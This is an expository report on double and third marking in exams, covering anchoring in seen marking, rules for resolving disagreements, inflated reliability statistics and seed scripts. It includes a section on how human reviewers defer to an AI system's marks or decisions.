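| Greek, blind, assistant | 2.16 | 16% | 5.5% |
| Greek, blind, experienced | 1.97 | 17% | 2.5% |
| Greek, seen, experienced | 0.67 | 50% | 0% |
| English, blind, assistant | 4.49 | 8% | 38.0% |
| English, blind, experienced | 5.64 | 3% | 51.5% |
| English, seen, experienced | 1.84 | 36% | 11.5% |

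In both subjects, the experienced examiners' marks differed from the first mark by about a third as much, on average, when they could see that mark. The effect was the same size in Greek, where most answers were right or wrong, as in English, where examiners had to judge quality. On 11 per cent of the English scripts, an experienced examiner marking blind was 11 marks or more away from the first mark, and nobody who saw the first mark was that far from it.

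Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks, though some had expected seeing them to save time. Seeing the marks did save time on reconciliation, which the principal examiner could do at only about five scripts an hour. In the two blind groups combined, 44.8 per cent of English scripts needed reconciliation, or about 18 hours' work for every 200 scripts marked. When examiners could see the marks, 11.5 per cent needed it, or less than five hours' work.

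Vidal Rodeiro had no true mark for these scripts. The original mark came from a single ordinary marker, so a second mark close to it might be right or might repeat the same error. She suggested that examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier judgement however hard they try, or that they may see why the first marker gave the mark and be happy to agree. Sending fewer scripts to the principal examiner for reconciliation is a real saving only if the remaining scripts did not need it.

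The average marks in English suggest that seeing the original marks influenced the second examiners. The original marks on 200 scripts averaged 22.1. The two experienced examiners averaged 25.3 on the same scripts when they marked blind, which was 3.2 marks more generous, but only 22.7 when they could see the original marks. Either the original markers were too severe or these two were too lenient. Seen marking hid about four fifths of the difference that blind marking revealed. This matters because a steady difference of this kind is the one error that a board can correct by rescaling.

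The experiment is an imperfect guide to live exams. The examiners met to discuss the mark scheme beforehand but did not go through full standardisation, which probably widened the gaps between blind marks. In each subject, only two people gave the seen marks.

### Fearnley's test against a senior examiner

An experiment by the exam board AQA did include a standard of correctness, because a senior examiner marked every script blind and Fearnley (2005) used those marks as the true marks. For *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, he chose a GCSE English paper worth 54 marks and an AS-level business studies paper worth 55, both with records of unreliable marking. He copied 100 scripts from each, removed the original marks and comments, and recruited 32 assistant examiners per subject. Sixteen marked all 100 scripts blind. The other sixteen worked in pairs, and the second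 examiner saw the first's marks and comments. One of the paired business studies examiners dropped out, which left seven pairs in that subject.

He paired the blind markers at random for one analysis. For a second, he re-paired them using their records from the previous summer, matching markers of similar consistency and putting a severe marker with a lenient one, hoping that their severities would cancel out. He matched all the seen pairs in the second way. The table gives the average distance from the senior examiner's mark.

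| Arrangement | English, one marker | English, pair's average | Business studies, one marker | Business studies, pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, random pairs | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Blind, matched pairs | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Seen, matched pairs | 3.8 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

In both English and business studies, the average of two blind marks was closer to the senior examiner's mark than a single mark was. With seen marks, the gain was smaller in English and absent in business studies. Pairing severe markers with lenient ones did not help. Random pairs did slightly better in English and equally well in business studies. However, the matching was based on only 15 to 25 re-marked scripts per marker, and recruitment problems disrupted some of the planned pairs.

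A fair comparison of blind and seen marking has to use matched pairs for both. In English, the gain was then 0.6 marks for blind pairs and 0.4 for seen pairs. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference is 0.2 marks on a 54-mark paper and the two groups were made up of different people.

The business studies result looks stronger, but the two groups had different standards. The seen group gave an average of 28.2 marks, against 25.6 for the blind group and 22.8 for the senior examiner. First markers in the seen group, who saw nobody else's marks, already averaged 28.4, so the generosity did not start with anchoring. The group's generosity helps to explain why pairing had no effect. If one marker is 5 marks too generous and the other 7, their average is 6 marks too high, which is also the average of their separate errors. Pairing reduces the average gap from the senior examiner's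 marks only on scripts where one marker is too high and the other too low, and this lenient group had few of those.

The clearest evidence of anchoring in Fearnley's data is how close partners' average marks were in the seen pairs. Calculated from his figures for individual markers, the typical difference between two partners' averages was 1.1 marks in English and 1.5 in business studies for seen pairs, compared with 3.1 and 3.3 for blind random pairs. Fearnley had tried to put severe markers with lenient ones in the seen pairs, so if seeing the first mark had no influence, their averages should have been further apart than those of random pairs.

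Seeing earlier marks may influence even senior examiners. A second senior examiner marked the 100 scripts after two assistants, with both sets of marks and comments in view. In English he averaged 33.6, closer to the two assistants (32.4 and 32.5) than to the senior examiner who marked blind (35.1) or the whole panel (over 36). His marks correlated at 0.96 with one assistant's and 0.92 with the other's. He may have been a severe marker, and in business studies his average was close to that of the senior examiner who marked blind. However, the re-markers in Murphy's and Vidal Rodeiro's studies were also experienced, and the marks they saw strongly influenced theirs.

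Fearnley concluded that even the gains from blind second marking were probably too small to justify the cost. The largest was 1.5 per cent of the available marks, or about a sixth of a grade. Random pairing made only 4 of the 16 blind English markers and 5 of the 16 in business studies significantly more accurate, and it made one business studies marker less accurate. Among the 15 second markers who saw a partner's marks, only one improved significantly when the two marks were averaged.

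### The case for showing the first marker's comments

Supporters of seen marking argue that two markers should pool what they notice. A second marker can misread a word or overlook a paragraph just as the first can, and the first marker's comment beside the relevant line may prevent that. In 2015, when Ofqual considered whether schools that query a result should get a blind re-mark, it noted that a re-marker who starts again may correct the old error but introduce a new one.

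The argument predicts that a second marker who sees the first one's work should be more accurate than a second marker who does not. To see when this is likely, suppose that a second marker who sees a first mark ends up somewhere between it and the mark that a blind reading would have produced:

seen mark = a × first mark + (1 − a) × own blind mark

The weight a measures how strongly the first mark influences the second marker. It is 0 for a marker who ignores the first mark and 1 for one who copies it. Seeing the first mark multiplies the gap between the two marks by 1 − a, so a can be estimated by comparing the average gaps in seen and blind marking. In Murphy's experiment a was about 0.5. Among Vidal Rodeiro's experienced examiners it was about two thirds in both subjects.

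A second marker who gives the first mark a weight of two thirds is in effect averaging two opinions without being asked to. In the earlier example of the 40-mark essay, each marker's blind mark has an error spread of 3.

| Final mark | Error spread if errors are unrelated | Error spread if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One blind mark | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The seen second mark alone | 2.24 | 2.65 |
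| Average of the first mark and the seen second mark | 2.55 | 2.78 |
| Average of two blind marks | 2.12 | 2.60 |

On this model, a seen second mark is usually better than a single blind one, as supporters of seen marking say. But averaging it with the first mark gives a worse result, because the first marker's opinion then counts twice, with a total weight of five sixths. A board should therefore let a seen second mark replace the first, and average the two marks only if the second marker was blind.

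Vidal Rodeiro's English results fit the model well. Each script had two blind marks from examiners who had not seen the original mark. The original marks correlated with the two sets of blind marks at 0.70 and 0.66, and the blind sets correlated with each other at 0.68. An average of two such marks, weighted two thirds and one third, should correlate with an independent third mark at 0.73. The seen marks correlated with the two blind sets at 0.74 and 0.73, so the examiners who saw the original marks added some information of their own. But agreement with other markers may still reflect shared tastes, and correlation does not measure severity, in which the seen marks largely followed the first marker.

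Two experiments that compared marks with a standard of correctness gave different results on whether seeing the first marks helps a second marker. In Ofqual's 2015 study, examiners who reviewed scripts with the original marks showing came closer to the average of many blind marks than examiners who re-marked once from a clean copy, as the model predicts. In Fearnley's study of an English paper, second markers who saw a partner's marks and comments differed from the senior examiner by 3.8 marks on average, and single blind markers by 3.9, so the comments hardly helped. In business studies, second markers who saw a partner's marks did worse than the blind markers, though the leniency of those who saw the marks accounts for at least some of the difference.

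Murphy, Vidal Rodeiro and Fearnley all compared scripts that showed the first marker's comments and marks with scripts that showed neither, so none of this evidence separates the effect of the comments from that of the marks. The case for seen marking rests on the comments, and most of the worry is about the marks, so a board could in principle show only the comments. But a comment such as "limited analysis" would still reveal roughly what the first marker thought.

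Seen marking can miss blunders that blind marking would catch. Suppose the first marker overlooks a page and gives an essay 10 marks too few, and a second marker reading it fresh would give exactly the right mark. With blind marking, the two marks would be 10 apart, far outside a tolerance of 4, and a third marker would look at the script. With seen marking, a second marker pulled two thirds of the way towards the first mark would give a mark only 3.3 higher, inside the tolerance, and nobody would look again. In practice, a good marker who spots a page without a single tick will probably correct the whole error, so visible annotations help in this case. A misreading with a confident comment beside it is more dangerous, because the page looks properly marked.

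### A person checking an AI's mark

A person who reviews an AI system's mark or decision is normally doing seen marking, because the reviewer can see the result, often with a written explanation that serves the same purpose as a first marker's comments. All the first markers in these exam experiments were human, and people may trust a program more or less than a colleague. But if the pull towards the first mark is anything like two thirds, it affects how organisations interpret such reviews.

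How often reviewers accept an AI's results is a poor measure of its accuracy. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, experienced examiners gave 3 per cent of English scripts the original mark when they marked blind and 36 per cent when they could see that mark, though the original marks were of the same quality in both cases. An insurer whose staff confirm 95 per cent of an AI's decisions on claims cannot tell from that figure whether the AI is excellent or the staff are very trusting.

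Reviewers are also likely to leave most of a consistent bias in place. The examiners whose own standard was 3.2 marks above the original marks kept only about a fifth of that difference when they could see those marks. If an AI marker were 3 marks too generous and its reviewers did the same, they would lower its marks by only about 0.6. An organisation that used the reviewed marks to rescale the AI's marks would also adjust them by far too little.

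Whether this deference does harm depends on which is the better marker, the AI or the reviewer. The table assumes that their errors are unrelated and that a reviewer who sees the AI's mark gives it a weight of two thirds.

| Final mark | AI's error spread 2, person's 3 | AI's error spread 3, person's 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Person alone, blind | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Person who has seen the AI's mark | 1.67 | 2.11 |
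| Average of the AI's mark and a blind human mark | 1.80 | 1.80 |

When the AI is the better marker, the reviewer's deference is close to the best possible weighting and beats a plain average. When the person is better, seeing the AI's mark makes them less accurate than they would be working alone. Blind marking gives the same result in both cases, so it is the safer choice for an organisation that does not yet know how good its AI is. Seen review looks weaker still if the errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer in the first column has an error spread of 2.03, no better than the AI alone.

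When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the pull of the first score can determine which one results. Suppose an insurer scores claims from 0 to 100 and pays those that score 50 or more. An AI gives a claim 62, and an employee who hadn't seen that score would have given it 41. If seeing the 62 pulls the employee two thirds of the way towards it, the employee gives the claim 55 and approves the payment, and the record shows that two reviewers agreed.

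Explanations may help or hurt, for the reason Wilmut gave about comments. If an AI cites the paragraph on which its mark depends, the reviewer can check it, and a wrong citation is easy to catch. But an explanation steers the reviewer towards the points the AI considered and away from those it missed. If the AI overlooked a clause in the policy, its explanation will not mention the clause, and only a reviewer who reads the policy without relying on the explanation is likely to find it.

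A commit-first rule is meant to keep the benefit of the explanation without the anchoring. The reviewer reads the case and records a mark before seeing the AI's mark and its reasons. The closest exam parallel is Ofqual's 2015 study, in which pairs of examiners marked the same scripts blind and then discussed the questions on which they differed. Their agreed marks were closer to the average of many blind marks than the marks from any other method in the study. Having two fresh marks may have helped as much as marking before seeing the other examiner's marks, since the study had no pairs in which one examiner saw the other's marks from the start.

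The rule would add little work where the reviewer has to read the whole case anyway, since Vidal Rodeiro's examiners worked no faster when they could see the marks. It would add much more where reviewers now only glance at the AI's answer. The rule also depends on the system storing the reviewer's first mark so that nobody can change it later. If reviewers can revise it without trace after seeing the AI's mark, the record will show independent agreement that never happened.

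An organisation can measure how far seeing the AI's mark pulls its reviewers towards it by hiding that mark in a random selection of cases. It divides the average gap between human and AI marks in ordinary cases by the average gap in the hidden cases, then subtracts the result from 1. In Vidal Rodeiro's English scripts, the gaps were 1.84 for seen marking and 5.64 for blind marking, which gives 0.67. The calculation needs no true marks, so it works even when nobody knows whether reviewers are right to follow the AI. The blind marks can also reveal that the AI is harsher or more lenient than its reviewers, which the ordinary reviews would have hidden.

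## Third markers and disagreement thresholds

Exam boards need a rule for scripts on which the markers disagree widely. Usually, two markers mark every script independently, and the board compares the gap between their marks with its tolerance. If the gap is within the tolerance, the candidate gets the average. If it is wider, a third marker reads the script and the board applies a resolution rule to set the final mark. American testing agencies call this extra reading adjudication.

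### Five resolution rules

If the tolerance is 4 marks, one marker might give an essay 18 out of 40 and another 26. The difference exceeds the tolerance, so a third marker reads the essay and gives it 23.

| Rule | How it works | Final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two | The board ignores the gap and averages the original marks | 22 |
| Average of three (parity) | All three marks count equally | 22.3 |
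| Tertium quid | The board averages the third mark with the nearer original mark | 24.5 |
| Replacement | Only the third mark counts | 23 |
| Discussion | The two original markers talk until they agree | Usually between 18 and 26 |

If a grade starts at 23, this candidate misses it under either kind of averaging but gets it under tertium quid or replacement. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common rules that testing agencies had reported in a national survey and found that the choice of rule may change the percentage of papers that pass.

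Tertium quid is very sensitive to the third mark when it lies near the midpoint of the original marks. If the third marker gives the essay 21, the nearer mark is 18 and the result is 19.5. If the third marker gives it 23, the nearer mark is 26 and the result is 24.5, so a two-mark difference in the third marker's judgement changes the candidate's result by five marks.

Some boards, including Hong Kong's, instead average the closest pair among all three marks. This usually gives the same result as tertium quid, but not if the third mark is an outlier. If the first two marks are 18 and 26 and the third is 35, tertium quid averages 26 and 35 to get 30.5, while the closest-pair rule averages 18 and 26 to get 22.

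### What a gap between two marks reveals

It seems obvious that an average of 18 and 26 is less trustworthy than an average of 22 and 22. For ordinary marking errors this is false. Call the two markers' errors e₁ and e₂. The error in their average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. The gap between their marks is e₁ − e₂, because the true mark cancels out. The covariance of these two quantities, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together, is

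covariance = (variance of e₁ − variance of e₂)/2

If both markers have the same error spread, the gap between their marks has zero covariance with the error in their average. Quantities with zero covariance can still be related in other ways, but these two are independent if the markers' errors jointly follow a bell curve. The size of the gap then gives no information about the error in the average.

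If each marker's errors have a spread of 3 marks, the average of two marks has an error spread of 2.12, whether the markers gave 18 and 26 or both gave 22. Two markers who agree may both be 3 marks too generous. Averaging in a third mark reduces the spread to 1.73 in either case. A board that sends its most disputed scripts to a third marker therefore gains no more accuracy than one that sends the same number of randomly chosen scripts.

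The result also holds when the markers' errors are correlated, but a low rate of disagreement can then be misleading. At an error correlation of 0.5, a tolerance of 4 flags 18 per cent of pairs, compared with 35 per cent when the errors are unrelated, yet the error spread of the average is larger, at 2.60. If an insurer's two reviewers rarely need a third, they may be making the same mistakes.

Real marking departs from these assumptions in ways that make gaps more informative. If one marker is less consistent than the other, a large gap is more likely to come from that marker's error. With error spreads of 3 and 5 marks, a 10-mark gap means the plain average is likely to be off by about 2.4 marks, toward the less consistent marker's mark. Giving the more consistent marker more weight corrects this without a third reading.

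Some scripts are also harder to mark than others. If marking errors have a spread of 2 on half the scripts and 4 on the other half, a tolerance of 8 flags almost only the hard scripts. A third mark then reduces the average squared error on the flagged scripts by 2.6, a modest improvement on the 1.7 for scripts chosen at random.

### Blunders and the size of the tolerance

A third reading is valuable, however, when one marker has blundered. If one marker misses a page and gives an essay 12 marks too few, the average of the two marks is 6 too low, and the gap of about 12 is a sign of the error.

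The tolerance determines how many blunders the board catches and how many ordinary scripts it re-reads unnecessarily. The table assumes that each marker has an error spread of 3, that their errors are unrelated, and that one pair of marks in 50 contains a 12-mark blunder.

| Tolerance | Ordinary pairs flagged | Pairs with a blunder flagged | Third readings per 1,000 scripts | Share of third readings that involve a blunder |
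|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 97% | 358 | 5% |
| 6 | 16% | 92% | 173 | 11% |
| 8 | 6% | 83% | 75 | 22% |
| 10 | 2% | 68% | 32 | 43% |

For every 1,000 scripts, raising the tolerance from 4 to 8 lets through about three more blunders and saves more than 280 readings. Most of the extra work under a tight tolerance is on scripts where two competent markers differed by chance. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, a tolerance of 4 marks on the English paper sent even more scripts, 45 per cent, to the principal examiner after blind marking.

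Differences in severity between markers make the problem worse. If markers' severities have a spread of 2, a tolerance of 8 flags 12 per cent of ordinary pairs instead of 6 per cent. Most of the extra gaps arise only because a harsh marker happened to be paired with a generous one. A board can avoid the extra third readings these gaps cause by rescaling the marks before comparing them.

### Why discarding the odd mark out can add error

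Tertium quid and the closest-pair rule are both based on the idea that the mark furthest from the others is probably wrong. That is a poor guess unless a marker has blundered.

The cost of the guess is easiest to see when three people mark every script and the board keeps the closest pair. With normal errors, the average of all three marks has an error variance of s²/3 and is independent of how the marks are spaced. Dropping the odd mark out moves the result away from that average by half the dropped mark's distance from it. This adds about 0.30s², so

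variance of the closest pair's average = s²(1/2 + √3/(4π)) ≈ 0.64s²

If the board pays for a third reading and then averages the closest two of the three marks, the result is less accurate than if it had averaged the first two. The average of two marks has an error variance of 0.5s², where s is the standard deviation of the error in a single mark. If s is 3, the error has a standard deviation of 2.40 for the average of the closest pair, 2.12 for the average of two marks and 1.73 for the average of all three.

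Laboratories face the same problem when two measurements of a sample disagree. Visagie and Lombard (2019), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest Among*, studied the tertium quid rule in the testing of coal, whose price often depends on its ash content. They calculated the distribution of the final estimate when the first two measurements differ by too much. With normal errors, the distribution has two peaks, one on each side of the true value, so the estimate is more likely to be somewhat too high or too low than exactly right. This happens because the two original measurements lie far apart and the rule always picks one of them. With Laplace-distributed errors, where very large errors are more common, there is a single peak at the true value.

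The better rule therefore depends on how often markers make gross errors. The next table gives the typical error on scripts flagged at a tolerance of 8, under the same assumptions.

| Rule | Ordinary script | Script with a 12-mark blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two | 2.12 | 6.36 |
| Average of three | 1.73 | 4.36 |
| Tertium quid | 3.42 | 2.66 |
| Replacement by a blind third mark | 3.00 | 3.00 |

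Tertium quid is the most accurate rule for flagged scripts that contain a blunder, but the least accurate for the rest, where even the third marker's mark alone is more accurate. If 22 per cent of the flagged scripts contain a blunder, as in the earlier table, the average of all three marks has the lowest typical error overall, at 2.56, against 3.26 for tertium quid. Tertium quid has a lower typical error than the average only when more than about 42 per cent of the flagged scripts contain a blunder.

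Few organisations know that percentage. Visagie and Lombard used data from 199 batches of coal to try to find out which kind of error they had. The Laplace distribution fitted the differences somewhat better than the normal one, but the batches varied too much for a firm conclusion. An exam board could learn more by having someone look for the cause of each large gap between marks. If one marker missed a page, the board has good reason to discard that mark, and if nobody finds a specific mistake, it can average all three marks.

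### Third scorers in Pennsylvania

The most useful test of these rules comes from a study of school essays in Pennsylvania, *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001). Students wrote four essays each, and two separate teams of three scorers marked every essay. Each scorer gave 1 to 4 points in each of five areas, so the combined total from two scorers could range from 10 to 40. Because every essay already had a third score from each team, Hill could apply any rule to both teams' scores and check whether the results matched.

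Hill first compared the two extremes, using no third scorer and using one whenever the first two scorers differed in any of the five areas. The strict rule required a third reading of 79 per cent of the essays. The correlation between the two teams' totals was 0.85 under both rules, and the average difference between them fell only from 2.6 points to 2.5. The proportion of essays on which the teams agreed to within 2 points rose from 56 to 68 per cent, but part of this rise occurred because third scoring made nearly all totals even numbers. When Hill also rounded the totals without third scoring up to even numbers, the 56 per cent became 64.

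He then looked at passing and failing, using a provisional pass mark of 25 points per essay and 75 over three essays. In the rules below, if a third scorer had read an essay, the student kept the two highest scores.

| When a third scorer read an essay | Essays re-read | Students passed by one team and failed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 9% |
| When one scorer passed it and the other failed it | 18% | 9% |
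| When its total was 21 to 24 | 15% | 8% |
| When either scorer was just below the pass mark | 28% | 9% |
| When the student's total for three essays was 71 to 74 | 7% | 8% |

The best rule left the teams in disagreement about 146 of 1,719 students and the worst about 150. Hill considered the last rule the most cost-effective because it required the fewest extra readings. In 2001, finding a student's three paper booklets again would have been too expensive, but on-screen marking removes that obstacle. Using more than one essay made a larger difference. When a single essay decided the result, the teams disagreed on 12 to 18 per cent of cases.

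Keeping the two highest of three scores also makes the marking more generous, because the lowest score is the most likely to be an underestimate. If errors are normally distributed, the average of the two highest marks is too high by 0.42s, or 1.3 marks for an error spread of 3. Under Hill's rules, the share of students who failed with both teams fell from 21 per cent to between 18 and 20. A board that wants to give borderline candidates the benefit of the doubt may choose this rule, but it shouldn't count the extra passes as corrected errors.

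A rule that removed much random error should have made the two teams agree more closely, but none of Hill's rules did. Closer agreement alone would not have shown that the teams were accurate.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The independence result applies to averages of marks. When each reviewer votes yes or no, disagreement is much more informative. Suppose two reviewers of insurance claims are each right 90 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Out of 100 claims, they agree on 82 and are right on 81 of those. They disagree on the other 18, where exactly one of them is wrong. A third reviewer who is also right 90 per cent of the time settles about 16 of these correctly, which brings the number of correct decisions to about 97. Three reviewers voting on all 100 claims would do no better, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

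A third reviewer is far less useful if some cases mislead everyone, because two reviewers who make the same mistake agree and the case never reaches the third. A third reviewer also helps less when the disputed cases are borderline. In Pennsylvania, an essay whose true total lay exactly at the pass mark would have divided any team, and the third scorer's vote would have been close to random. When a third scorer decided the single essays on which two scorers had split, the teams still reached opposite results on 13 per cent of essays. The figure would have been 18 per cent if a pass had required both original scorers to pass the essay, and 14 per cent if a pass from either had been enough.

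An organisation can choose cases for another reading by how close their scores are to the pass mark instead of by disagreement between markers. *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* (Miao, Sinharay and colleagues, 2023) evaluates this approach for an American licensing test, with second marks going to candidates in a critical range of scores.

### Errors that a tolerance misses

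A tolerance detects only errors that push two marks apart. Suppose a harsh marker, who is usually 3 marks too low, and a generous one, who is usually 3 too high, both give an essay 18, so the gap is zero. After correction for severity, their marks are 21 and 15, and that gap of 6 would warrant a second look under a tolerance of 4.

Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, examined how much a third-rater rule missed in the Test of Spoken English, an American exam for people whose first language is not English. They analysed the April 1997 scoring session with FACETS, a program that fits a single statistical model to all the ratings, estimates factors such as each rater's severity, and predicts each rating. Fit analysis then picks out examinees whose ratings differ from the predictions in unusual ways. Myford and Wolfe found that the third-rater rule was important but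 not sufficient for quality control, because it could miss other anomalous ratings. They recommended also using fit analysis, so that an expert could review suspect sets of ratings before the scores went out.

These anomalies occurred in a test that worked well overall. *Monitoring Sources of Variability Within the Test of Spoken English Assessment System* (2000), an earlier study of the February and April 1997 sessions, found that the test separated examinees into eight statistically distinct groups. Fit analysis can also flag ratings that are correct, such as those of a candidate who speaks fluently about one topic and badly about another.

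### How third marking makes reliability look better

Testing programmes usually report how closely their markers agree, but a third marker can make that figure almost meaningless. If the board replaces an outlying mark and then measures agreement between the remaining marks, the figure leaves out the disagreements it was meant to capture. Johnson, Penny and Gordon warned in 2000 that some rules for resolving disagreements may artificially inflate reliability.

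Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, found an extreme example at an American university he calls Grand Plains. Two members of staff scored each of 113 student assignments from 0 to 4 on five aspects of writing. If their scores differed by more than one point on any aspect, a third person scored that aspect, and the university normally averaged the two closest scores. Depending on the aspect, only 11 to 16 per cent of the assignments needed a third score.

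The university reported reliabilities between 0.56 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Szafran recalculated them from the original pairs of scores and got between 0.09 and 0.47. For one aspect, attention to audience, context and purpose, the figure fell from 0.69 to 0.09. He then replaced the scores with random numbers and applied the same procedure ten times. The average reliability was 0.64, almost as high as the university's average of 0.67.

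Szafran also describes a second panel, which had scored 132 other assignments. Its original scores had an average reliability of 0.75 on the same five aspects, compared with 0.31 for the first panel, and the replacement procedure raised its figures by much less. This matches McCormick's 2009 finding that the inflation is greatest when the original agreement is worst, so the reported figure is most misleading when the marking is least reliable. Anyone who uses a third marker should report the agreement between the first two before any resolution, which requires no extra marking. The same applies to an organisation that publishes how often its AI system and its staff agree.

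The same problem makes it hard to interpret a study from the Basque Country that favoured tertium quid. *Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task* (Elosua Oliden, 2022) compared tertium quid, parity and averaging the raters' marks on a writing test for professional use, both on all the data and on the discrepant marks alone. Tertium quid did better on measures of reliability but worse on unidimensionality, the degree to which the marks reflect a single underlying ability. A rule that discards outlying marks is likely to do well on reliability whether or not it is more accurate, so the reliability result is weak evidence for using tertium quid.

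Third-marker rules can also change how people mark. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* (Linacre, 2002) describes assessments in which, if two ratings differ by more than one point, a third rating replaces the more discrepant one. Raters who are discrepant too often have to retrain and may lose their jobs, so they learn to give the marks they expect their partners to give. To see the effect on the statistics, Linacre invented ratings for seven pieces of work on a six-point scale, in which judges never differed by more than one point on the same piece.

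Linacre then fitted a Rasch model, which places pieces of work on a scale according to the odds of each rating. The scale stretched over about 40 logits, where each logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Real assessments with this kind of rule sometimes report ranges of more than 30 logits. Such ranges make judges appear able to tell the pieces apart with near certainty, but the judges have only learned to avoid disagreement. Linacre concludes that each rating should contribute independent information, and that two judges who always agree amount to one judge. His ratings were invented, so they show how forced agreement would appear in the data but not how often raters conform.

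A company that judges its reviewers by how often they overturn an AI's decisions creates a similar pressure. An exam board that wants honest second marks should instead judge its markers on seed scripts, which already have agreed marks.

### Third readings when only a sample gets two marks

On many American state tests, only 10 to 20 per cent of answers get a second mark, which is used to measure how consistent the scoring is. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, argues that scorers should not resolve disagreements in this sample, because doing so treats students unequally. He imagines two students who give answers of similar quality. One answer falls in the sample and receives a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other is marked only once, and its score of 0 stands.

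Palermo recommends that programmes wanting the greatest accuracy mark every answer twice and resolve every disagreement. Other programmes can adjust scores statistically for differences between scorers. To find unreliable scorers, he prefers seed scripts, which he calls validity responses, and he suggests re-marking the work of anyone who does badly on them. If comparing the two marks reveals an obvious error, he suggests erasing both and having the answer marked afresh. His argument for equal treatment is sound for ordinary differences of judgement, which are common and can raise or lower a mark. It is weaker for blunders, since few candidates would accept that a board had found a missed page and left the mark unchanged for the sake of equal treatment. Erasing the marks solves this, provided the board does the same for any obvious error it finds outside the sample.

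### What the third marker should see

If the third marker's mark goes into a formula, the third marker should mark blind. Suppose that seeing both original marks pulls the third marker two thirds of the way towards their midpoint, the same weight as in Vidal Rodeiro's study. The third mark then equals the average of the two original marks and the mark the third marker would have given blind. That is a good final mark if it replaces the others, but if the board averages it with the two original marks, the third marker's blind mark has a weight of only one ninth.

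A third marker who reads the earlier comments can find out why the marks differ, and may notice, for example, that one marker wrote nothing on the last page. A commit-first rule keeps this advantage if the third marker gives a blind mark, then reads the comments and records whether either of the others made a specific mistake. Mixing disputed scripts with ordinary ones is also worthwhile, because a marker who knows that two colleagues disagreed may choose a middling mark to be safe.

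The original markers can also discuss their scores together. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) summarises a 2005 experiment in which Johnson, Penny and three colleagues compared discussion with averaging, judging both by how closely the results matched an expert committee's scores. The two methods were almost equally accurate for single overall marks and for separate marks on style, conventions and sentence formation. For content and organisation, discussion came slightly closer to the committee's scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging never had the higher correlation with the committee's scores.

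The main worry about discussion is that the more forceful marker will decide the score. In the 2005 experiment, discussed scores matched one marker's original score more often than the other's, though this trend was not significant either. The discussed scores in these cases still correlated at 0.86 with the committee's, so accuracy apparently did not suffer. Dominance does little harm if the more persuasive marker is usually the better one, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that holds elsewhere.

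In Denmark, markers normally discuss their marks. For the English exam at business high schools, they each mark the scripts alone and then meet in pairs to agree on a final mark. Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced markers, who each marked 15 scripts. Some talked more than their partners, but she found that they took part on broadly equal terms and believed they had reached the most accurate marks possible. She had no independent standard to check this belief against. Ofqual's 2015 study is better evidence for discussion because it had such a standard.

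## Checking only some cases

In England most exam answers are marked once, and the boards re-read only a sample of each marker's work. Re-reading one script in twenty lets the board correct any error in that script and estimate how well the same person marked the other nineteen. After the results come out, a school can ask the board to look again at a particular script. An organisation whose AI system decides thousands of cases can seldom pay people to read them all, so it too has to choose which ones they check.

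### How many seed scripts a board needs

A board compares a marker's marks on seed scripts with the agreed marks. It uses the average difference to rescale a severe marker's marks. It uses the spread of the differences to identify an inconsistent marker, whose scripts it has to give to someone else.

Suppose a marker of the 40-mark essay is 2 marks too harsh and has an inconsistency with a spread of 3. The average over n seeds varies by chance around the true severity, with a standard deviation of 3/√n. With four seeds that is 1.5 marks, so a fair marker can easily look harsh and a harsh one fair. If the board accepts wrongly flagging 5 per cent of fair markers and missing 10 per cent of those who are d marks out, it needs

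n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × s/d)²

seeds, where s is the marker's inconsistency, and 1.96 and 1.28 are the points on the bell curve that match those two risks.

| Marker's inconsistency | Seeds to detect 2 marks of severity | Seeds to detect 1 mark of severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 43 |
| 3 | 24 | 95 |
| 4 | 43 | 169 |

The agreed marks also contain errors. If these have a spread of 2, the 24 seeds become 35.

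Few human markers would see that many. England's 72,000 markers handle an average of about 220 scripts each. If one script in 20 were a seed, a typical marker would see 11 in a season, and the board would have only about a 60 per cent chance of catching a marker who was two marks too harsh.

Boards also need more seeds than necessary if they only count how often a marker falls outside a tolerance. With a tolerance of 4, a fair marker with a spread of 3 does so on 18 per cent of seeds, and one who is two marks too harsh does so on 28 per cent. Telling these two markers apart takes about 200 seeds, because the count ignores the direction of each difference and most of its size. Averaging the differences instead takes 24 seeds.

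Rescaling a marker's marks takes fewer seeds than confidently accusing the marker. In the earlier example, raw marks had an error spread of 3.61. Correcting each marker by the average of five seeds reduces this to 3.29, and using 24 seeds reduces it to 3.06. With only two seeds, the correction is so uncertain that it makes the marks slightly worse, at 3.67.

Seeds can also identify an inconsistent marker, though less precisely. With 24 seeds, a marker whose true spread is 3 may have a measured spread anywhere between 2.1 and 3.9. A limit that wrongly stops 5 per cent of markers with a true spread of 3 will catch about 87 per cent of those with a true spread of 4.5.

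A team leader who samples a marker's work with the marks showing will tend to underestimate the marker's errors. If seeing the marks pulls the leader's own marks two-thirds of the way toward them, as Vidal Rodeiro's scripts suggest, a marker who is two marks too harsh will appear to be only about 0.7 marks too harsh.

Checking a sample is a poor way to find blunders. If a marker makes one gross error in every 100 scripts, there is only a 21 per cent chance that any of the 24 seeds contains one, and blunders in scripts that nobody re-reads go uncorrected.

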